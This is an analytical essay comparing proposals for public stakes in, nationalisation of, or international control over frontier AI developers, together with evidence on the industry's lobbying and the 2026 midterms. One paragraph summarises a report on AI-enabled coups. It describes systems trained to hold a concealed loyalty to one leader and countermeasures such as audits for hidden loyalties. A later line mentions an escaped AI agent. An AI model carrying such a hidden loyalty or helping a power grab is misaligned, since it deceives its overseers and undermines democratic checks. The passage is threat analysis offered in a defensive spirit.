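U.S. Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes much further because the government's shares would carry votes. It would impose a tax that companies could pay only in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury. The Treasury would then own half of the 200. Later share sales would trigger the tax again, so a company that sold ten shares to raise money would have to give the government another ten.

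The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore cover chipmakers and robot manufacturers as well as frontier developers. But a laboratory with no sales would be exempt, however dangerous its model. A company just below the threshold would also have a strong reason to stay there, since crossing it would cost its owners half the company. Companies with other businesses, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, would have 90 days to separate those businesses from their AI operations.

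Seven commissioners would control the public's votes. The president would choose four from lists by the Senate majority leader and three from lists by the Speaker of the House, all subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to one party. The seats would include one for labour, one for someone with experience of AI and one for public safety or national security. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or work for them within five years of leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025, however, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission who had the same protection.

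*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, promises that the commission would use its shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people". The bill contains no separate veto, so this power would have to come from the commission's half of the shareholder votes and the board seats those votes could win. With half the seats, public directors could defeat a motion but not carry one. They could therefore block a model's release if managers needed the board's approval, but could not order managers to stop a release that didn't need it. For the fourth safety task, a rule requiring board approval for large training runs and releases could matter more than the exact size of the stake.

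The bill would improve on present law in other ways. Shareholders could not sue public directors for putting safety ahead of profit, and those directors could see internal test results. However, the bill would give the fund half of every class of shares, apparently including the special class that lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors. The commission would then share that power with the Trust, and neither could use it alone.

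### The clause that would keep the race going

A fund that owned half of every competitor could use its votes to slow the race between them, but the bill would largely prevent this. It forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate, or have the effect of coordinating, the competitive conduct of rival companies. If the commission voted to delay new models at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, any other shareholder in those companies could argue that it had broken this rule.

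The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordination, because the public directors at every company would have the same goals. It fears that they would weaken competition across the industry, which is a reasonable concern for prices and product quality. For safety, though, some coordination is the main advantage of common ownership, and the bill tries to rule it out. An exception for limits on dangerous training and releases would let the commission slow the domestic race while the ban still covered prices.

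### Would shareholders vote to stop?

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, which comes to $350 billion. Divided among about 340 million people, that is roughly $1,030 each. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing.

The calculation leaves out where the cash would come from. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would have to come from company dividends. The public would own half of each company, so the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to receive $350 billion. That $700 billion is about ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, before any costs. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn far more than Anthropic, but politicians who had promised every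 household a cheque would still have a reason to press for quicker profits.

Suppose halting a dangerous product would cut the fund's value by a tenth, costing each person about $100 a year. At the usual American value of $10 million a life, that loss would be worth accepting to reduce one's yearly risk of death by just one in 100,000, so people who believed a serious warning would probably vote to halt. If the payment had grown to $40,000 and replaced their wages, the same halt would cost them $4,000 each. To support it, they would need to believe it reduced their risk by forty times as much, and they would have no salary to fall back on.

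Alaska shows how strongly people defend even a small payment. The state pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to roughly $1,000. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it in full. But Alaska's fund invests in many industries and countries, so closing one oil field would hardly affect its value. An AI fund could also exchange its shares in AI companies for a broad mix of investments. Its recipients would then lose little if AI development were halted, but the fund would lose its votes in those companies.

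A golden share gives a government control over a company without a claim on its profits. The one the Trump administration obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025 gave it a veto over some of the company's decisions. A golden share in each frontier developer could let officials block a release without losing any dividend income. This would work much like a regulator's power to block models, so it would need the same safeguards against a president who used it to reward allies.

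*No One Can Control the Future* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, opposes both public stakes in AI companies and safety vetoes over them. It argues that training a model on humanity's books and art does not give the public ownership of it. But the case for a safety veto doesn't depend on who deserves the profits. The article also recalls that politicians treated Facebook as a permanent public utility shortly before teenagers began to leave it. This is a fair warning against assuming that today's leading companies will last, though a company could cause a catastrophe without lasting dominance.

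BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee on 18 June. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

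### Public models beside private ones

A government can build its own AI and leave existing companies with their owners. Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest example. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total is about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations.

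Apertus was trained with fewer than the 10^25 operations at which both Sanders's bill and Anthropic's proposed rules start to apply. It therefore gives schools and hospitals an alternative to corporate AI without adding a competitor at the frontier, but it cannot make the frontier companies more careful.

Public ownership also brings political pressure. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* points out that a government model's designers would have to decide which sources to trust, and that the answer might change with the party in power. Apertus reduces this danger because its developers published the model and details of its training data, so critics can inspect them and keep an unaltered copy. But publishing a model that could help someone design a weapon would be reckless. A public laboratory at the frontier would therefore have to keep its models secret, and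 citizens would lose much of their ability to check the laboratory.

In Italy, the Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) replies that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under national control. The best safety argument for a public laboratory is that engineers who have trained a large model for the state are better able to tell whether a company's test results are reliable. This would help with the third safety task even if few people used the public model.

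### The case for nationalisation

In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 AI companies would in effect become part of a national security project led by the US government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought it unlikely (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

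In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. He attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he calls permission to harm up to 50. That description is unfair, because companies would still face lawsuits and criminal charges for smaller accidents. But he has reason to be uneasy when a company proposes the threshold at which the government may stop it.

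The comparison with weapons supports public control of the most dangerous models, since few people would let a company sell nuclear bombs even if it were audited. Nationalisation would also end the race between domestic companies and let a minister halt training without a court case. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman also complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. Nationalisation would help less with this, because the government that runs the security agencies would also run the industry.

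The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, so taking over OpenAI and Anthropic could cost $3.4 trillion, about half of what the federal government spends in a year. That total values OpenAI at $1.4 trillion and Anthropic at $2 trillion, a valuation it reached only briefly. Ackerman rejects any bailout and jokes that the owners should get $20 and bus fare, but a court would be unlikely to agree.

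Il Foglio reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, suspects AI companies want the government involved so that it will take over their legal liabilities. If he is right, a badly designed nationalisation would defeat the first safety task, because the government would pay investors for their shares and taxpayers would take on the lawsuits.

### The case against

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, makes the free-market case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and public stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft". He argues that markets show which ideas work because many companies can try. A government that owned AI, he says, would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches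 to develop, and politics would influence its choices. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument is convincing for tutoring programs, but not for a model whose first failure might be impossible to correct. His objection also applies less to some of the proposals he groups together than to others, since full ownership requires officials to choose a technical approach but a non-voting stake doesn't. The general rules he prefers could give an independent body the power to stop a dangerous training run, which would achieve one of the main aims of nationalisation without a change of owner.

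Cowen objects that governments lack the ability to build frontier AI. According to TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he notes that private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state is far more powerful. A nationalised laboratory could lose many of its best researchers, as OpenAI nearly did when its board dismissed Altman. Their departure might make the world safer by slowing development if they stopped working on frontier AI, but if they joined a foreign competitor, it would weaken the country's laboratory and strengthen a rival.

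### One project or several

In 2024, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether Western countries should combine their AI efforts in a single project. This would end the race between Western companies but might prompt China to move faster. The project could have better security, though it would also be a more attractive target for spies. Forethought was uncertain about the overall effects on racing and security, and tentatively opposed a single project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

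Forethought's 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation is needed to seize a country. Many coups fail because some of these people refuse to help. The head of an AI project might train systems to obey him personally, hide this loyalty while the systems spread through the army and civil service, or keep the most powerful hacking and strategy abilities for himself. The report recommends training models to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to equally capable systems.

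A company's chief executive could also try to use AI to seize power, so private ownership is not a complete defence. But he would have to gain control of an army, whereas a president already commands one. Having several separate developers also means that courts and legislatures can obtain capable AI from another source. A government that nationalised frontier development could preserve some of this protection by keeping two laboratories under different authorities and giving the legislature its own technical staff. It would then have to stop the laboratories from racing each other.

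### An international laboratory

Supporters of an international AI project often take CERN as their model. Twelve European countries founded the physics centre in 1954. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. The founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results. An AI laboratory could copy the funding and the equal votes, but if it also published the weights of a dangerous model, anyone could use that model.

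The United States might also refuse equal votes in a project that depended on its companies and computers. Forethought has therefore suggested modelling the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Each member's votes depended on how much it had invested. The American share began at about 61 per cent, and major decisions also needed the support of partners with at least another 12.5 per cent. The American share shrank as more than a hundred countries joined. A similar AI project could start with the United States and a few allies, which would make it easier to found than a second CERN but would leave the founders in control for years.

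The members would also have to decide who held the weights. They could encrypt the weights and divide the key among eight countries, so that five had to agree before anyone could load the model. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the country with the data centre could get them by seizing the machines while they were running. The members could reduce this risk by spreading the computers across several countries, so that none had enough to run the whole model, but this would make the work slower and more expensive.

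The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 helped to found a competing network, Intersputnik. A second satellite network did no harm, but a second frontier AI project would restore the race. To discourage one, the AI project's members could restrict sales of advanced chips to outsiders and offer them access to the project's AI in return for inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. Such pressure might work on a country with no AI industry, but it would be much less effective against China, which has strong developers and makes some of its own chips.

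An earlier attempt at international ownership failed because the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once a system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. If the United States led in AI, it might similarly insist that China admit inspectors before receiving any share, and China might insist on the reverse order.

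The US and Chinese governments have not publicly come close to discussing joint ownership. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not limit what either country trains. Trump also cited competition with China in September as a reason to keep development moving, according to CoinGape.

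### How the proposals compare

The table compares each proposal with today's private ownership, assuming that no new regulator accompanies it.

| Safety task | Non-voting stake | Sanders bill | Public laboratory | Nationalisation | International project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bear the cost of harm | No change | Slightly better | No change | Probably worse | Depends on the treaty |
| 2. Remove the gain from racing | No change | Little change | No change below the frontier | Better at home only | Much better if China joins |
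| 3. Inform overseers | No change | Better | Slightly better | Better for ministers, worse for the public | Better for members |
| 4. Halt in time | No change or worse | Partly better | No change | Better if ministers are willing | Depends on the voting rule |
| 5. Protect income and influence | Some income | Income and some influence | Little change | Income, but more dependence on the state | Depends on how members share the gains |
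| 6. Prevent unchecked power | Little change | Mixed | Slightly better | Much worse | Better than nationalisation, but still concentrated |

The Sanders bill does slightly better on the first task because its directors could consider harm to outsiders and because it bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. Without that ban, investors might expect the government to save a company it half owned, so they would worry less about a ruinous accident. If a court awarded large damages against the company, the public would still bear half of the fall in its value.

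An international project has the best chance of ending the race, but it needs an agreement between governments that do not yet accept limits on their own developers. Nationalisation needs only one government, so it is quicker to achieve but more dangerous if that government abuses it. If officials had to choose before a treaty was possible, a golden share in several private developers would let them halt a release while leaving other companies able to expose their mistakes. The golden share would work only if somebody inside each laboratory could warn officials in time and the holder of the veto did not profit from the company's shares.

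## Evidence on whether reforms survive the industry's political influence

An audit law, a golden share and a nationalisation bill would all have to pass a legislature that AI companies can lobby. Venkatesh's case for ending capitalism's predominance depends on the premise that owners will block or undo safety rules. The more often they succeed, the weaker regulation is as a plan and the more reason there is to go further.

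### Whose preferences US policy follows

The best-known evidence for the premise is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 proposed changes in national policy that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

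Gilens and Page found that support from middle-income Americans and support from affluent Americans each predicted, when taken alone, whether a policy passed. When they put all the groups into one regression, the effect of middle-income support almost vanished. The government adopted about 18 per cent of proposals that a fifth of affluent people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four fifths supported. Business groups had nearly twice the estimated effect of groups with mass memberships. Gilens and Page later answered critics on Election Law Blog, restating their conclusion that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence over policy.

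The critics mainly argue that the two income groups rarely disagree. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of them. They then counted how often each group got its way on the other 185.

| Who wanted the change | Policies | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
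| Rich for, middle against | 107 | 40 | 67 | 37% |
| Middle for, rich against | 78 | 20 | 58 | 26% |

The rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87, a difference that could be due to chance. A safety law that the public wants and the rich oppose would fall in the second row, where about one proposal in four passed. If each attempt independently had that chance, five attempts would give a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same opponents come back each time, but a law defeated one year can still pass in a later one.

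Two other critics challenged the statistics. Bashir's *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) argued that the regression tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin because preferences are so highly correlated. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* showed that policy ends up about where it would be if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent, even on issues where the two groups' support differs.

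Enns has since gone further. Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires ...”?*, questions him about a new article, which traces Gilens's original result to a Simpson's paradox, a pattern that appears in part of the data and misleads about the whole. A reader's comment under the post suggests a simple illustration. Suppose legislators weigh rich and poor equally, so a proposal's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support. Now look only at two disputed proposals, one with 30 per cent of the poor and 70 per cent of the rich behind it, and one with the reverse. Each has a 50 per cent chance. Support among the poor rises from 30 to 70 per cent and nothing changes, so the poor seem to have no influence, although legislators gave them exactly half the weight. (The rich seem to have none either.)

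So the claim that ordinary voters have no influence looks wrong. The influence of the very rich is harder to measure. A household at the 90th percentile earned roughly $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to a dentist's income than to that of an investor in OpenAI. Gelman still thinks that the really rich have much more influence than other people, and Enns agrees that influence probably rises towards the top but says these data can't show it. Branham and colleagues' count also compares only households, so it doesn't test Gilens and Page's finding about business groups. That finding matters more for AI, because the opposition to safety laws comes from companies and their investors, while affluent people in general may well want the laws.

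Another of Gelman's readers raises a problem that no reanalysis of this dataset can fix. Pollsters ask about proposals already under discussion, and perhaps a proposal gets that far only if some faction of the very rich supports it. If so, the rich could lose half of the recorded disputes and still control which proposals are discussed.

### What AI money bought in 2026

The 2026 midterms gave this debate a new test case, in which two networks of super PACs spent money on opposite sides of AI regulation. (Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Half of the money it had raised came from Anthropic, according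 to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
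| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats. It lost most of its risky bets. The largest was in South Carolina, where two allied committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In North Carolina, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* credits the network's advertising with helping Laurie Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary, but she lost in November.

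Leading the Future's best-known victory is weaker evidence of the industry's influence than it looks. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after the group spent $8 million against him. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the side with more AI money lost. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats with Public First's help.

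Both networks mostly stayed out of the close contests in the autumn. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a calculation by the Intercept that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Technology billionaires personally gave much larger sums, also with poor results. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Republicans did badly in general that year, so we can't attribute those results to voters' views on AI.

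Election results are a poor measure of whether donors get what they want, which is votes in Congress. A candidate can win with a donor's support and then oppose the donor's policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out for the kind of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Spending can also frighten other politicians even when the donor's candidate loses. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes the head of a campaign group who thinks the purpose of the spending was intimidation, but a former Biden adviser told NDTV Profit that members of Congress now fear the voters more than the money. How the new Congress votes in 2027 will be better evidence than either opinion.

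It is easier to use political spending to block a bill than to pass one. A federal law must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and needs the president's signature, so opponents have to stop it at only one of these steps. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman told supporters of regulation that nothing would pass without those 60 votes.

### Bills that failed, shrank or passed

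California's SB 1047 best fits the premise that the industry can block reforms. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down fully. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Legislators softened it, partly on Anthropic's advice, so that the state could no longer sue over careless practices before a catastrophe had happened. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's size would miss smaller dangerous models and give the public false confidence. His objection is serious, and some independent researchers also disliked the bill, so the veto doesn't prove that the industry dictated the outcome.

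A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the published protocols but dropped the auditors and the shutdown requirement. New York also weakened its law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it only after agreeing on changes that cut the fines to a tenth and removed the bar on release. Both states' final laws kept the third safety task, true information for overseers, but not the fourth, halting in time.

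The industry's attempts to block state AI laws altogether have gone worse. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the defence budget. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes federal override as still a central dispute between the two sides in November 2026.

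Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke favourably of New York's law when the governor signed it. The companies may have accepted the laws because the laws required little of them. Both already published safety policies, so the extra cost was small, and a law that everybody must follow removes the advantage of a rival that publishes nothing. Or the companies may have expected to lose and settled for the mildest version on offer. I don't think the record shows which explanation is right, and each may be true of different companies. Either way, the clearest counterexample to the premise would be a costly safety duty imposed on frontier developers against their united opposition, and no American state has yet imposed one.

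AI companies have been divided over disclosure and testing, whereas Venkatesh's premise treats capitalists as a class with shared interests. One company paid for the campaigns of politicians whom OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was paying to defeat. OpenAI's employees were also a constraint, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many of them protested about the Bores race.

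### What voters say they want

The public mostly wants more regulation than it has. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI faster, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In the autumn the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, and 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. I put more weight on Gallup's figures because the institute campaigns for that position and its 64 per cent combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban.

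In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Just before the election, however, HR NEWS reported that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both findings can be true because asking directly about one issue makes it seem important, and the exit poll's question also covered data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills. People who vote against data centres for that reason may not care whether AI models are audited.

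None of these figures measures support for public stakes or nationalisation. Voters who want strict tests at OpenAI may not want the Treasury to own it, and those who like the idea of an annual cheque may never think about the tests. Support for economic changes can also shrink once a campaign starts. In 2013 Swiss voters considered capping executives' pay at twelve times that of the lowest-paid worker in the same company. The two sides were level in a poll about a month before the vote, but 65 per cent voted no. Polls of this sort are evidence about what a legislature could adopt, but not about what would be safe, because respondents have no special knowledge of which rule would stop a dangerous model.

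### If influence grows with automation

The evidence so far comes from a period when companies still needed workers and customers. Butterick makes the premise much stronger by arguing that this will change. He draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that some technologies favour a particular distribution of power, whatever their makers intend. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that only large growers could afford. Because the machine worked well, small growers disappeared, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

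Butterick expects AI companies to replace a lot of labour, then give people cheap or free goods, perhaps including food and health care, to keep the public on their side. People who depend on a company for these things will hesitate to vote against it. The Constitution's protection of speech prevents the American government from stopping someone's unemployment benefit because he criticised it, but a private company could withdraw its benefits under the terms of a contract. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Butterick doubts that people could still force reforms once companies no longer needed their labour.

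If he is right, the record of 2024 to 2026 makes reforms look more durable than they are, because it covers a period when the industry's influence was near its lowest point. But his argument against funding public benefits through taxation is weak. Butterick, who is a lawyer in several lawsuits against AI companies, rules it out because he thinks the companies would never consent to high taxes, but companies don't have to consent to taxes. The industry has also so far become less popular as it has become richer, which is not what one would expect if cheap products made the public loyal to it. A defender could fairly reply that the free goods haven't arrived yet.

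He ends with some hope for reform, asking readers to vote for people who take their rights seriously and writing that AI companies currently "need us more than we need them". That is a reason to pass laws soon, similar to the argument for sharing ownership while workers can still strike.

### The same obstacle, only larger

The industry's political influence also counts against replacing the economic system, because AI companies' owners would lose far more from expropriation than from an audit law. At a combined valuation of $3.4 trillion for OpenAI and Anthropic, a campaign that made uncompensated expropriation one percentage point less likely would be worth $34 billion to their owners. If an audit law would cost them $10 billion (an invented figure), making it one point less likely would be worth $100 million. The two AI networks together spent about $117 million in the midterms, mostly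 over rules like an audit law. Anthropic and Andreessen were on opposite sides of that dispute but would presumably both oppose expropriation.

Berlin comes close to providing a real example. In 2021, about 59 per cent of the city's voters supported taking over the flats of its largest private landlords. The vote wasn't binding, and four years later the city still hadn't taken them over.

So the premise can't support replacement over reform without another argument, and its supporters offer several. The history of Britain's steel industry weakens the first, which is that replacement has to succeed only once. Britain nationalised the industry in 1951, began selling it back in 1953, nationalised it again in 1967 and privatised it in 1988.

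Another reply is that people will fight harder for ownership than for audits, because a share in the profits is easy to explain and worth money to each voter, while the benefit of an incident report is small and remote. This is probably partly true, though Sanders's bill has no cosponsors yet.

Owners will also resist less if the government pays them. They may hardly resist at all if it pays full market price, but taxpayers then have to pay the $3.4 trillion, and the opposition comes from them instead of from shareholders.

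I think the strongest reply is that estimates based on ordinary years leave out how a crisis or a mass movement can change what is possible. The British government that nationalised coal and the railways in the late 1940s came to power after a world war, and its party had been committed to common ownership since 1918. But crises help reformers too. In the early 1960s, a US Senate bill to tighten the rules for new medicines had stalled and been much weakened when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. They also learned that a single reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration had kept it off the American market. Within months, Congress passed a strong law without a vote against it, and the drug companies stayed private. A crisis therefore makes both systemic change and institutional reform more likely, but does not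 obviously change which is the more likely of the two. Whichever side has a draft ready has the advantage. Neither side can count on a crisis, since the first AI crisis large enough to change politics might also do damage that nobody can repair.

A financial crash is the one case I can see where the order might reverse. Shareholders of a failing company often want the government to buy in, as Tokyo Electric's need for rescue after Fukushima showed. House progressives already expect something similar, and in October 2026 they introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom ends badly, according to HR NEWS. A government that rescued an AI company could ask in return for a veto over dangerous training runs, and the owners would be in no position to refuse.
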